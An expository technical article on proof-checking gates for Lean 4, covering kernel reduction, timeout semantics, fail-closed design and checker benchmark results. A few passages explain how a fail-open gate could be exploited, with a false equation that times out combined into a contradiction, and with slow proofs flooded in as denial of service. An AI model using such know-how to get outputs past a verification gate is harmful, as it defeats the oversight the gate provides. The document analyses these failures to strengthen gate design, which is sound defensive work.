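# Slow proofs, resource limits and timeouts in proof-checking gates

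## How a proof reaches a gate and what the checker does with it

A proof-checking gate lets an output through only when a program has accepted a formal proof about it. The output may be the proof itself, as in a mathematics competition for AI systems, or software submitted with a proof that it meets its specification. A formal proof is written in a language exact enough for a program to check every step. People write and check such proofs with proof assistants, and Lean 4 is the usual choice for proofs that AI systems write.

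Some proofs, including valid ones, take hours to check, fill the checker's memory, or prevent it from ever finishing. Whoever runs a gate therefore has to set limits on time and memory and decide what happens when a check reaches one. How much this matters depends on what the checker does with a proof.

### From source text to the kernel

Take a theorem with very little in it:

```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
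```

The statement comes after the colon and the proof after the `:=`. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

According to *Elaboration and Compilation* in the official manual, The Lean Language Reference, a parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator, the large part of Lean that turns source text into formal objects, then fills in what the source omits. In this case, it must determine that the numerals are natural numbers, which of Lean's many additions the plus sign stands for, and which value `rfl` applies reflexivity to. In longer proofs it also runs tactics, small programs that construct proof steps. The result is a proof term, the complete formal object that encodes the proof. For this theorem, the term is roughly `@Eq.refl Nat (2 + 2)`, the reflexivity proof for the natural number 2 + 2. The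 kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks the term.

Nobody has to trust the elaborator to be correct. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, treats tactics as untrusted code because the kernel rejects the faulty term that a faulty tactic produces. But elaboration can run arbitrary code, including code that reads and writes files, so building a stranger's proof carries the same security risk as running a stranger's program. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. It also warns that a hostile build can compromise the machine, after which no further check can be trusted.

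A gate therefore has to separate the build from the check. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a working example, which Lean's developers made for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The organiser writes the statement in a trusted file and the contestant supplies a solution file. Comparator builds both files and writes an export file for each inside a sandbox, which restricts what the running code can access. Outside the sandbox, it compares the two statements, checks that the solution uses only permitted axioms, and passes the solution to the kernel. The organiser can also run the solution through nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

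An export file is a plain serialized copy of definitions and proof terms. The one for `two_add_two` would hold that theorem and everything it depends on, down to the definitions of addition and the natural numbers. In the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of Lean checkers, export files range from 292 bytes for a single declaration to 5.9 GB for Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. Any program that does the kernel's job can read such a file without the rest of Lean. "Checker" here means any of these programs, including the official kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker written in Lean.

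By this stage the submitter's tactics are no longer involved, and the kernel runs none of the submitter's compiled code. But the kernel still computes, and the proof term determines what it computes.

### Two plus two

The kernel's central check on a theorem is to work out which statement the proof term proves and confirm that it matches the statement the author declared. For example, suppose the author declares 2 + 2 = 4 and supplies the term `Eq.refl (2 + 2)`, which proves 2 + 2 = 2 + 2. The two statements are written differently, so the kernel may accept the proof only if they are definitionally equal, meaning that it can confirm they are equal by computing, without being given a proof. The left-hand sides already match, so the kernel only has to compare 2 + 2 with 4.

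The kernel does this by reduction, which means computing an expression step by step towards a simpler form. One kind of step is unfolding, the replacement of a defined name by its definition. A few unfoldings lead from the general-purpose plus sign to addition on the natural numbers, which has two rules, with $S(n)$ standing for the number after $n$:

$$n + 0 = n, \qquad n + S(m) = S(n + m).$$

Since 2 is $S(S(0))$, the rest is mechanical:

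$$2 + S(S(0)) \;\to\; S(2 + S(0)) \;\to\; S(S(2 + 0)) \;\to\; S(S(2)),$$

and $S(S(2))$ is 4. In practice the kernel takes a shortcut. It has built-in versions of addition, multiplication, exponentiation and a few other operations on numerals, so once the unfolding is done it adds 2 and 2 in one step, as a calculator would.

Either way the author wrote one word and the checker did the arithmetic. *Notes on Lean* puts the general point this way: the kernel's definitional equality alone determines whether `rfl` works as a proof. (When a person types the theorem into Lean, the elaborator makes the same comparison first and the kernel repeats it. A program that constructs proof terms directly can skip the elaborator's pass.)

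Nothing here requires the sum to be small. The Ackermann function, a standard example of explosive growth, needs only three rules:

$$A(0,n) = n+1, \quad A(m+1,0) = A(m,1), \quad A(m+1,n+1) = A(m, A(m+1,n)).$$

The Ackermann function has small values at first, such as $A(2,2) = 7$ and $A(3,3) = 61$, but $A(4,2) = 2^{65536} - 3$, a number of 19,729 digits. A few lines of Lean can define the function by plain recursion and state that last equation as a theorem, with `rfl` as the proof. The right-hand side is easy to compute because exponentiation is built in. The left-hand side grows only by adding one at a time, so a checker that follows the rules would need around $2^{65536}$ additions. The proof is valid in the sense that the two sides are definitionally equal, but no checker that works this way will ever confirm it. The length of a proof therefore puts no useful upper bound on the time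 it takes to check.

Real checkers avoid a lot of work by evaluating lazily. Suppose one side of a comparison applies a definition with ten layers of other definitions beneath it, and the other side applies one with twelve. The checker unfolds the deeper one first, since this may lead to the definition on the other side. If both sides apply the same function, the checker compares the arguments and may never evaluate the function. It also stores the results of failed comparisons to avoid repeating them. *Definitional equality*, a chapter of the same guide for checker writers, warns that the order of these heuristics has a significant effect on speed.

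File size is a poor predictor of checking time too. The official checker needs 0.38 seconds of processor time for the 3.6 MB file with Lean's most basic definitions, but 14 seconds, about 37 times as long, for a valid 111 KB stress test. The Arena calculates these times from instruction counts.

### The argument from cheap checking

Proposals to put AI systems behind gates rely on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof requires searching an enormous space of candidates, whereas a checker examines only the one it is given. A simple trusted program can therefore screen the work of a powerful untrusted one, and nobody has to understand how the untrusted program found its answer.

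Because proofs are easier to check than to find, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems come with a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof certificate. They compare discovering a proof to finding a needle in a haystack and verifying it to confirming that it is a needle, and they add that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for verification. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rely more heavily on checking being easy. They want DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run AI to operate only with a proof of safety, and they expect the proofs to be checked in advance or in real time. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) suggests that consequential actions by AI agents carry succinct certificates where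 this is feasible. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) formalises the search for a proof that a program $P$ is safe as finding some $p$ that counts as a proof of $\mathsf{Safe}(P)$ in a fixed theory. It also points out that some safe programs have no such proof.

Checking ordinary proofs takes little processor time. The official checker gets through all of Mathlib, which hundreds of people have built over years, in 33.7 minutes of processor time. In *Time spent on checking proof terms*, Ho (2024) asked why Lean moves on so quickly at the end of a proof, while the older assistant Coq often pauses to recheck it. Mario Carneiro, whose thesis describes Lean's type theory, replied that Lean's kernel does recheck the proof but that this is "usually not a bottleneck".

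Dalrymple and colleagues give a figure of a few hundred lines of code for a proof checker. That indicates how easily people can audit the checker, not how long it runs. The figure comes from Norman Megill, who created Metamath, a proof system in which the proof names every inference and the checker mostly substitutes and compares. In Lean, a proof can leave out a calculation, as `rfl` does, and the checker then has to do it, which can be slow.

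So the argument must assume that the check will finish within the operator's resource budget, whatever a generator submits. The Ackermann theorem shows that this assumption, as stated, is false for Lean. It might still be enough to assume that every proof worth accepting either checks quickly or has an equivalent that does. Mathlib is encouraging but not strong evidence for this, because its human contributors take some care to limit the computation they leave to the kernel. A proof generator may not do the same unless it is trained or told to.

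### How a check can end

A check can end in six ways.

| Ending | What happened | What it settles about the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The checker examined everything and found no error | The term proves the statement, provided the checker is sound |
| Reject | The checker found a violation of the rules | This term does not prove the statement, though another might |
| Decline | The checker stopped deliberately, at a feature it does not support or at its own budget | Nothing |
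| Timeout | A limit on clock time or counted work ran out (Lean counts work in heartbeats, roughly a thousand small memory allocations each) | Nothing |
| Out of memory | The check needed more memory than it could have, and the operating system usually killed it | Nothing |
| Crash | The checker failed for some other reason, such as a bug or an overflowing call stack | Nothing |

Only acceptance and rejection are verdicts on the proof. Other outcomes, such as timeouts and crashes, describe one run of one checker under particular limits. Lean Kernel Arena makes this distinction in its exit codes, the numbers that a program returns when it stops. According to its page for *Checker "always-decline"*, 1 means that the proof is invalid and 2 means that the checker declined. The Arena counts timeouts and crashes as declined and leaves them out of its correctness scores. Some checkers classify some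 of these outcomes themselves. The Arena's page for *Checker "evmlean"* describes one that runs as a metered program on a blockchain and reports a decline when its budget runs out.

Different checkers can produce nearly every result on the list for the same valid file. One of the Arena's tests is a large set of definitions and proofs about Cedar, a language for access rules. The official checker accepts it in about two and a half minutes. Evmlean declines it, a checker written in the typesetting language TeX runs out of time, logos-kernel crashes, and a checker written in COBOL rejects it. Of the last four results, only the rejection is a verdict, and it is wrong. Checkers can also wrongly accept proofs, as nanoda did with certain proofs of a contradiction until its developer fixed the faults.

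A timeout is harder to interpret than a wrong verdict, because an outside observer can't tell a slow valid proof from a slow invalid one. The Lean Language Reference acknowledges that a specially constructed input can even make Lean's type checker run forever. As far as Lean's developers know, this has happened only when someone caused it deliberately, and they add that in practice apparent non-termination cannot be told apart from a sufficiently slow program.

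## Three views of what a timeout means

When a check times out, the gate's operator still has to decide what to do with the submission. Gate operators and checker developers have settled on different rules, based on three views of what a timeout means. On the refusal view, the submitter was responsible for supplying a proof that the checker could finish within the limit, and did not. On the no-verdict view, the timeout applies only to one checker and one budget, so the operator should record the case as undecided and run it again. On the known-cost view, the operator made the mistake earlier, by starting a check without knowing how long it could take.

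The views have one thing in common, which is that none of them lets the submission through.

### Why the gate stays shut

Suppose a gate accepted a proof whenever checking it timed out. It would accept the theorem $A(4,2) = 2^{65536} - 3$ with `rfl` as its proof, which would do no harm because the equation is true. But the next submitter could change the 3 to a 4. The new equation is false, and a checker that computes the left-hand side by the rules would take about as long to refute it as to confirm the true one, so the gate would accept it too. Since the true equation also has a quick proof, the submitter could then combine the two into a contradiction and use it to prove any statement, including that a dangerous program is safe.

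According to Reservoir, if the command succeeds, Comparator guarantees that the solution proves the right statement from permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. A run that times out has not succeeded, so the operator has no guarantee.

Security engineers call this failing closed, and they usually trace the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Saltzer and Schroeder list "fail-safe defaults" as one of eight design principles and credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. The rule is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The default is no access, and the designer specifies the conditions that grant it. For a proof-checking gate, the only such condition is that the checker accepts the proof. A gate that admits everything the checker has not rejected relies on exclusion, so a proof can get through if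 the checker times out, crashes or runs out of memory.

Saltzer and Schroeder's reason is that a faulty mechanism based on permission tends to refuse people it should admit, which somebody soon notices, whereas a faulty mechanism based on exclusion tends to admit people it should refuse, which may go unnoticed in normal use. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

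"Somebody soon notices" may not hold for a proof-checking gate, though. A person whose valid proof times out will complain, but an AI system that produces thousands of candidates may drop that proof and try the next. The operator will then never learn that the limit is too low unless someone records the timeouts.

Failing closed also does not protect the gate itself. Saltzer and Schroeder list denial of use as a kind of security violation, alongside the unauthorised release and modification of information, and their examples include crashing a system and disrupting its scheduling. Someone who floods a gate with slow proofs is attacking it in this way, and succeeds if the gate stays shut for everyone. Fail-safe defaults therefore determine what gets in, but not what a timeout implies about the proof or who should bear the consequences.

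### A timeout as a refusal

Codewars, a website of programming exercises, has about the simplest rule possible. According to Codewars' *Lean*, the site's instructions for the language, a solution has 20 seconds to compile. If it compiles in time and passes, the "Attempt" button turns into a "Submit" button. A valid proof that needs 25 seconds never gets that far. There is no category for undecided cases, and the user's remedy is to write a faster proof. (The instructions still describe Lean 3, the previous version of the language.)

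Limits such as twenty seconds can be defended on principle, though they could also be mere housekeeping. The principled defence came up in a discussion of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, asked whether human judges would be unable to say why they should trust Lean's solution or why it deserved gold. Daniel Selsam, who was helping to draw up the rules, answered that the organisers wanted to honour the spirit of the contest and accept only high-level proofs. If a fancy decision procedure won gold with incomprehensible low-level proofs, Selsam would see that more as a quirk of the test than as progress in AI.

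The draft rules therefore gave Lean ten minutes to check a proof. If a team wanted its system to use Sturm sequences, a classical method for counting the real roots of a polynomial, it would have to include formal proofs of every fact the system needed about them, and Lean would have to check everything within the ten minutes. The library of background mathematics would not count towards the time, because the organisers would check it once beforehand. Selsam added that the organisers could force proofs to be higher-level by shortening the limit. They also considered restricting which library theorems a system could use, but later that month Selsam dropped the idea and proposed to count any formal proof that Lean could check in a "reasonable" amount of time.

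On this view, the limit is part of the standard, much as a word limit is part of the rules of an essay competition. A proof that exceeds the limit does not meet the standard, whatever its other merits.

There is also an argument from who can do something about it. The operator can only wait, but the author of a slow proof can usually write another. For the Ackermann theorem, induction gives closed forms for the first few rows:

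$$A(1,n) = n+2, \qquad A(2,n) = 2n+3, \qquad A(3,n) = 2^{n+3}-3.$$

The definition then turns each value in the next row into a value of $A(3,\cdot)$:

$$A(4,0) = A(3,1) = 13, \quad A(4,1) = A(3,13) = 65533, \quad A(4,2) = A(3,65533) = 2^{65536}-3.$$

A Lean proof along these lines never makes the kernel count upwards one at a time. Refusing the `rfl` version means some work for the author, but the theorem can still be proved. If the operator had to run every check until it finished, any stranger could use up as much of the operator's computer time as they liked.

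The argument about burden is stronger than the one about quality, because checking time is a poor measure of how high-level a proof is. A proof with a million tiny steps may check quickly. How much can be checked in ten minutes also depends on the checker, since the fastest one in the Lean Kernel Arena checks Mathlib about 32 times as fast as the official one.

The refusal view also causes a problem when a timeout is recorded as a failed proof, because the operator knows only that the check didn't finish. SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* builds on a project that the mathematician Terence Tao started on magmas, which are sets with a single binary operation and no further rules. Each problem asks whether one equation implies another in every magma, and a Lean judge checks the contestant's answer. The judge allows 300 seconds per proof and returns one of five statuses: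 accepted, unparsed, malformed, incomplete proof or incorrect. None of them means undecided, so a valid proof that runs too slowly is presumably recorded as a failure.

The challenge's troubleshooting notes have an entry for this case, "Lean timeout on valid proofs". Contestants who run the judge's script directly get a default limit of 120 seconds, so a proof that needs 200 seconds fails on their machine but passes in the official evaluation. SAIR Foundation describes the judge as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A limit on clock time can't ensure that for proofs close to the limit, because a busy computer may take 310 seconds to check a proof that takes an idle one 290.

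In practice the rule is fairly mild. A contestant's program has an hour for each problem and can send the judge another proof after a failure, so it mainly loses up to five minutes to a timeout. The organisers also separate their own faults from the contestants', so a badly formed problem raises a configuration error, not a verdict on an answer. They could similarly give timeouts a separate status.

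### A timeout as no verdict

Since a timeout describes only one run of one checker, a different version, machine or limit may bring an answer.

A timeout may have little to do with the proof itself. The current release of the official checker times out on one 24 KB test in the Lean Kernel Arena. A nightly build of the same checker from November 2026 accepts the file, and tenet, a checker written in C#, rejects it. The Arena classes the test as a corner case in which either verdict is acceptable. An operator who had recorded the proof as refused because of the timeout would have to reverse the entry after a routine software update.

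A checker can also lose the ability to handle a test. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion thread about the benchmark, Breitner (2026) described moving some tests to a newer version of Lean so that nanoda would accept one of the proofs. Lean4Lean then had trouble, and the Arena showed some tests as declined pending an update to Lean4Lean.

The Arena's ranking applies the no-verdict view. It sorts checkers first by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept, then by how many valid proofs they wrongly reject, then by their time on Mathlib, and only then by how many tests they decline, timeouts included. Evmlean, the metered blockchain checker, gives no verdict on 55 of the 247 tests with a known answer, including Mathlib, but gets the rest right. It therefore ranks above Lean4Lean, which checks all of Mathlib in 40 minutes but wrongly rejects seven valid proofs.

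This is good support for the claim that running out of time differs from giving a wrong answer. It is weaker support for giving a submission another try, because the Arena tests checkers against answers known in advance, which the operator of a gate doesn't have.

Evmlean's budget counts operations instead of seconds. According to its Lean Kernel Arena page, anyone can replay the same call, so an outsider can confirm that the budget ran out, which isn't possible with a clock timeout. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, that checker declines what it can't handle to avoid rejecting it falsely, much as evmlean does. In the current round it has still accepted two invalid proofs and rejected a valid one, so a checker that is willing to decline can still be wrong when it does give a verdict.

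Sometimes the customer chooses the budget. Axiom's proof-checking service lets callers set the limits, and its example uses 120 seconds and 4,096 MB of memory. Two callers who set different limits can get different outcomes for the same proof, and it would be odd to blame the proof for the difference.

If a timeout means "undecided", nothing determines when to stop rerunning the proof. The `rfl` proof of the Ackermann theorem, for example, will time out on every rerun, however large the budget. The operator has to stop at some point, and the last timeout then has the same effect as a refusal.

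A timeout can also be evidence about a proof without being a verdict on it. If invalid proofs run out of time more often than valid ones, each timeout makes it somewhat likelier that the proof is invalid. Whether to act on that evidence depends on the stakes. For example, in the Proover Competition, a contest for proof checkers, each checker gets 100 proofs, half of them invalid, and has 30 seconds for each, according to the competition's *System Design & Delivery*. A checker can answer good, bad, unknown or timeout. It earns 2 points for identifying a bad proof, 1 for identifying a good one, and none for answering unknown or timeout. It loses 1 point for calling a good proof bad and 10 for calling a bad proof good.

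Let $p$ be the probability that a proof is good. The expected scores are

$$\text{answer "good"}: \; p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10, \qquad \text{answer "bad"}: \; 2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p.$$

Giving up is the best choice only when $p$ is between 2/3 and 10/11. A checker with no evidence about a proof, so that $p$ is still 1/2, gains half a point on average by calling it bad. The contest has a separate status for timeouts, but its scoring rewards checkers for reporting them as rejections unless the proofs that time out are mostly valid. To get an honest record of undecided cases, the scoring has to ensure that guessing doesn't earn more points on average than giving up.

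### A timeout as a design fault

Under both of these rules, the operator learns how much time and computing resources a check needs only by running it. Others would rather know this beforehand. Their case is strongest when there is no time for a second attempt. If one of Tegmark and Omohundro's drones has to wait for a rerun, it stays on the ground, just as it would if its proof had been refused.

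Half of the magma challenge already works in a way that makes costs predictable. To show that one equation does not imply another, a contestant can submit a finite magma as a table, and Lean tries every assignment of its elements to the variables. A magma with $n$ elements and an equation with $k$ variables give $n^k$ assignments. One of the challenge's equations is

$$x = (y \diamond (z \diamond w)) \diamond (u \diamond v),$$

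with six variables and four operations. For a magma of five elements, that makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ assignments and 62,500 table look-ups, which the operator can work out before starting.

The formula is more useful here than a cap on size. The challenge limits these certificates to 20,000 bytes, enough for a table of about 80 elements. But $80^6$ is roughly 262 billion assignments, far too many to check in 300 seconds. An operator who knows the formula can reject such a table immediately. No comparable formula exists for the other half of the challenge, where contestants prove implications with any Lean code they choose.

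Another approach is to break the check into small pieces. The Proover Competition's *Proof Structure* lets a checker call an automated theorem prover on an unexplained step, but only with that step and its premises. The checker may not re-prove the whole conjecture. A single step can still be hard, so these rules do not bound the checking time.

Metering can shift the cost of checking a slow proof to the person who submits it. On Ethereum, the blockchain whose virtual machine evmlean uses, the sender of a transaction sets a limit on the computation and pays for the amount used. evmlean currently exceeds the main network's limit on program size, so checking proofs this way would require a network with a higher limit.

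Its results also show that a meter limits the work but doesn't predict how much will be done. Evmlean declined Mathlib in no measurable time, but spent 6.3 minutes on a valid 315 KB file before declining it. On six tests, the Arena's time limit stopped Evmlean before it reported anything, so an operator would still want a time limit separate from the meter.

The obvious objection is that nobody has a general way to predict what resources an arbitrary Lean proof will need without running it. The operator can respond by restricting the form of proofs, but this excludes some proofs or makes them harder to write. Alternatively, the submitter can declare how much the proof will need, and the checker can stop when it reaches that amount. Reaching the limit then shows that the declaration was false, which gives the operator a reason to refuse the proof whether or not it is valid.

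### Where the rules part

The gate stays shut under all of these rules, but the submission's later fate differs.

| | Refusal | No verdict | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Failed | Undecided, with the checker, version and limit | Over the calculated or declared cost |
| Next step | The author writes a faster proof | The operator reruns it with a larger budget or another checker | The author changes the proof or corrects the declaration |
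| Counts against | The proof, and possibly its author | Nobody | The author, if the declaration was false |

How a gate records timeouts matters most when someone uses its results for another purpose. If a developer trains a proof-writing system on them, counting timeouts as failures will push the system away from slow proofs, while leaving timeouts out of the data will teach it nothing about speed. An operator can also combine the rules, for example by publicly refusing proofs that exceed a short limit and privately rerunning a sample of them to see how many were valid.

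### What would decide between them

How much the timeout rule matters depends on how long a short proof can take to check. If checking time grew roughly in line with file size, a cap on size would make timeouts so rare that the rule for them would hardly matter. The Ackermann theorem rules out this relationship for contrived proofs, though it might hold for ordinary-looking ones.

Every rule also assumes that the check stops when it reaches the limit. If Lean's built-in limits don't cover some of the kernel's work, the operator needs a time limit outside Lean, and the outcome again depends on the machine.

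Refusing a proof that times out is fairest when any competent checker would be slow to check it. If one checker finishes in a second and another can't finish in an hour, refusal penalizes the author for the operator's choice of software, and adding a second checker is a better remedy than allowing more time.

The right response to a timeout also depends on how often machine-generated proofs would exhaust a sensible budget. If they almost never do, a person can look into each timeout, and generous reruns use little compute. If a generator produces slow proofs in bulk, by accident or on purpose, those reruns become the easiest part of the gate to attack. The known-cost view would avoid this problem if someone can bound in advance the resources a check will need, without excluding the proofs that people want.

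Refusing proofs that time out loses some valid ones, rerunning them uses computer time and delays the answer, and restricting the form of proofs makes more work for authors. A few lost proofs matter little in a mathematics contest. When a hospital is waiting for the software being checked, a lost proof or a day's delay could be more serious.

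## Why a short proof can take exponential time to check

The Ackermann theorem is slow to check because it contains one enormous calculation. A proof with only small calculations can be just as slow if the checker repeats one of them often enough. Good checkers avoid most repetition by recording earlier results and doing the quickest steps first, but neither method always works.

### Forty definitions and a trillion leaves

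Take a file about binary trees that begins like this:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tree → Tree → Tree

def t0 : Tree := .leaf
def t1 : Tree := .node t0 t0
def t2 : Tree := .node t1 t1
def t3 : Tree := .node t2 t2
```

Every definition after `t0` uses the previous one twice, so `t1` has two leaves, `t2` has four and `t3` has eight. If the file continues this pattern to `t40`, it has only 41 short definitions, but the last one describes a tree with $2^{40}$ leaves, or about 1.1 trillion.

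Lean accepts the definitions quickly, since to check `t40` it only has to know that `t39` is a tree. The trouble starts when a proof makes the checker look inside. Suppose the file has a second series, `u0` to `u40`, with the same definitions under different names, followed by the theorem `t40 = u40` with `rfl` as its proof. The checker unfolds both names and has to compare `node t39 t39` with `node u39 u39`. It compares the left branches, `t39` and `u39`, and then the right branches, which are `t39` and `u39` again. If $C(k)$ is the number of leaf comparisons needed for `tk` and `uk`, then

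$$C(0) = 1, \qquad C(k) = 2\,C(k-1), \qquad \text{so } C(k) = 2^k.$$

At ten million leaves per second, this takes about 107 seconds for $k = 30$ and about 30 hours for $k = 40$. A checker that records the equality of `t39` and `u39` the first time it compares them can look up the result the second time. It then needs about $k$ steps, so forty levels take no noticeable time.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/repeated-subproblem"* has nearly this shape. It compares two descriptions of the same tree of depth 20, which gives about a million pairs of nodes, only 20 of them distinct. The official checker accepts the file in 32.8 milliseconds, about as long as it takes on tests that require almost no work, so it evidently keeps such a record. The checker called mini runs out of time.

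Rocq (formerly Coq) repeats some of this work. Courant and Leroy (2025) timed a similar comparison at depth 15 in *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker*. Rocq took 0.018 seconds, about 200 times as long as a checker they designed to share results.

Sometimes the checker doesn't need the whole tree. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/shared-subterm"*, two functions measure the leftmost path of a tree of depth 1,000. Written out in full, the tree has around $2^{1000}$ nodes, which no computer could store, but the path passes through only a thousand of them. The official checker finishes in 62 milliseconds because it follows the path through the shared form, while three other checkers reach the 40-second limit.

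### Copying the rest of the proof

An export file can share expressions without naming them. It stores each distinct expression once and refers back to it wherever it occurs again, so a small file can represent a very large term. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/app-lam"* relies on this. At each of its $n$ levels, a constant takes two identical functions as arguments, and the file stores them as a single expression.

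A checker has to infer the type of every part of a proof term. If it doesn't record the types it has already inferred, it checks the shared part twice at each of $n$ levels, which takes around $2^n$ steps in total. Recording the types removes this doubling, but checking can still take quadratic time. The function at each level can mention every variable introduced further out, so a checker that substitutes into the whole body each time it enters a function does up to $n$ steps of work at each level.

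The official checker needs 4.87 seconds and 1.4 GB of memory for this 1.2 MB file. Three checkers, including mini, hit the 70-second limit. Mini finishes the two tests described next in about a second each, so its timeout here is more likely due to a missing record of types than to general slowness.

Comparing two related checkers suggests how much time the substitution takes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a modified copy of nanoda, the independent checker that Comparator can run. The copy identifies a variable by the number of enclosing functions between its use and the place that introduced it, so the checker can enter a function without substituting anything. On `app-lam`, nanoda takes 4.33 seconds and nanobruijn takes 32.5 milliseconds, which is about 133 times faster. The copy also has different caches, so the way it identifies variables may not account for the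 whole speedup.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/let-ladder"* isolates a similar cost in `let`, which gives a value a name for use in the rest of an expression. With only two names, the expression would be

```lean
let a := 0; a + (let b := 0; b + (a + (b + 0)))
```

and the test has 2,000. A checker can replace `a` by its value throughout everything that follows, then do the same for `b`, and so on. Each replacement goes through the rest of the expression, so the total grows with the square of the number of names. Alternatively, the checker can note each value in a list and look it up where the name occurs, which makes the total linear. Here nanobruijn loses its advantage: it takes 1.66 seconds and nanoda 0.70.

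Applying functions raises the same choice. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/beta-ladder"*, the checker has to feed 2,000 zeros one at a time into 2,000 nested functions, whose innermost body adds up all the variables. Any checker needs 2,000 of these steps, which logicians call beta steps. If each step copies the applications still to come, the number of copies is

$$(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 + 0 = \frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

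or 1,999,000 for $n = 2000$. A checker that keeps the values in a separate list leaves the body as it is and does linear work.

Better bookkeeping doesn't help with every test. A Church numeral represents the number $k$ as a function that applies another function $k$ times. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/church-numerals"* multiplies 120 by 121 in this form, then 121 by 120, and compares the results. Both sides come to $120 \times 121 = 14{,}520$ applications of the same function. The intermediate terms share nothing, so the work is quadratic by construction.

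These are the times that the Arena gives for the current round:

| Test | File size | Growth | Official checker | Fastest checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `app-lam` | 1.2 MB | $2^n$ without a record of types; $n^2$ with one, if the checker substitutes | 4.87 s | 6.91 ms |
| `let-ladder` | 458 KB | $n^2$ by substituting, $n$ by recording | 1.01 s | 2.75 ms |
| `beta-ladder` | 451 KB | $n^2$ by copying, $n$ with a list of values | 1.67 s | 3.37 ms |
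| `church-numerals` | 9.6 KB | $n^2$ | 51.3 ms | about 1.3 ms |

The official checker avoids exponential time in `app-lam` but, judging by its times, takes quadratic time in the first three tests. Quadratic growth is far milder, but it still makes a cap on file size less effective. A `let` ladder ten times as long would fit in a file of less than 5 MB. If the growth stayed quadratic, the official checker would need about 100 seconds for it, and memory might run out first because the copies take up space. Lean's developers have already cut the time for the first three tests by about half in the November 2026 nightly build.

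### Choosing what to unfold

Comparing two expressions gives a checker more ways to be slow, because it can often reach the same answer by either a short computation or a long one.

The quickest equality tests need no unfolding. If both sides are the same object in memory, they are equal. Lean also counts any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the checker only has to compare the statements. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/irrelevance-before-evaluation"* contains a proof that takes a quadratic number of steps to evaluate, but a checker that applies this rule first never evaluates it.

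When the quick tests don't settle the matter, the checker has to decide which definition to unfold. Logicians call unfolding "delta reduction", and the kernel's policy of unfolding only as far as a comparison requires is lazy delta reduction. Courant and Leroy give an example with a deliberately naive way of computing powers of two:

$$\exp(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n = 0,\\ \exp(n-1) + \exp(n-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

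Suppose a checker has to compare $\exp(40)$ with $\exp(39) + \exp(39)$. If it unfolds the left side once, the two sides are identical. If it instead starts by evaluating the right side, and keeps no record of intermediate results, it reaches the case $n = 0$ about $2^{40}$ times. This is the 30-hour computation from the tree example.

Unfolding both sides at once can also be slow. Courant and Leroy define "even" and "odd" in terms of each other, so that a number is even if the one before it is odd, and odd if the one before it is even. To compare $\text{odd}(999999)$ with $\text{even}(1000000)$, a checker should unfold only the right side, which then becomes identical to the left. If it unfolds both, it gets $\text{even}(999998)$ and $\text{odd}(999999)$, which is the same problem with slightly smaller numbers, and it can repeat this for nearly a million rounds.

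When both sides apply the same function, the official checker compares the arguments first. This order suits Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/args-before-unfold"*, which applies the function `count` to 1,000 on one side and to 999 + 1 on the other. A checker can confirm that the arguments are equal in about a thousand steps, and then it doesn't need to evaluate `count`, which takes about $n^2$ steps, or around a million for each side. The official checker accepts the file in 40.3 milliseconds and the fastest one in 1.44, while three checkers run out of time.

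Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/discarded-argument"* is faster to check in the opposite order. Its function `dropArg` returns zero whatever its argument is, and the two sides apply it to `count` of 200 and `count` of 201. Unfolding `dropArg` leaves zero on both sides. A checker that starts with the arguments evaluates both and finds that they differ, which doesn't settle whether the two sides are equal. The official checker needs 169 milliseconds, about four times as long as for `args-before-unfold`, although the numbers are only a fifth of the size. The checker mini needs 37 milliseconds here but was one of the three that ran out of time on `args-before-unfold`, so it probably unfolds first. Some checkers are fast on both tests. For example, logos-kernel needs less than two milliseconds for each.

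Libraries also come to depend on a particular order of checking. *Definitional equality* warns that even careful projects such as Mathlib will end up with code that is quick to check only because of the order the official kernel happens to use.

Users of Rocq, formerly Coq, ran into the same difficulty. When both sides of a comparison apply the same function, Rocq compares the arguments from last to first before unfolding it. When the functions differ, it uses numerical priorities to choose which to unfold first, and users can change these with the `Strategy` command. Courant and Leroy consider this reasonable but say that any such strategy can go so badly wrong that a check doesn't finish in a reasonable time, citing Jason Gross's MIT thesis, *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at Scale* (2021). Someone writing a proof can use `Strategy` to remedy the problem, but only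 after somebody has worked out which comparison went wrong.

Their own checker starts on the arguments and both unfoldings, switches between them, and stops as soon as any of them gives an answer. If the shortest derivation that settles a comparison has $s$ steps, the time is at most on the order of $(k+1)^{2s}$, where $k$ is the largest number of arguments that any function takes. With two arguments and ten steps, this is $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, so the guarantee is weak in practice. But a checker that follows one route at a time has no such limit, because it can spend any amount of time on a bad route even when a short one exists.

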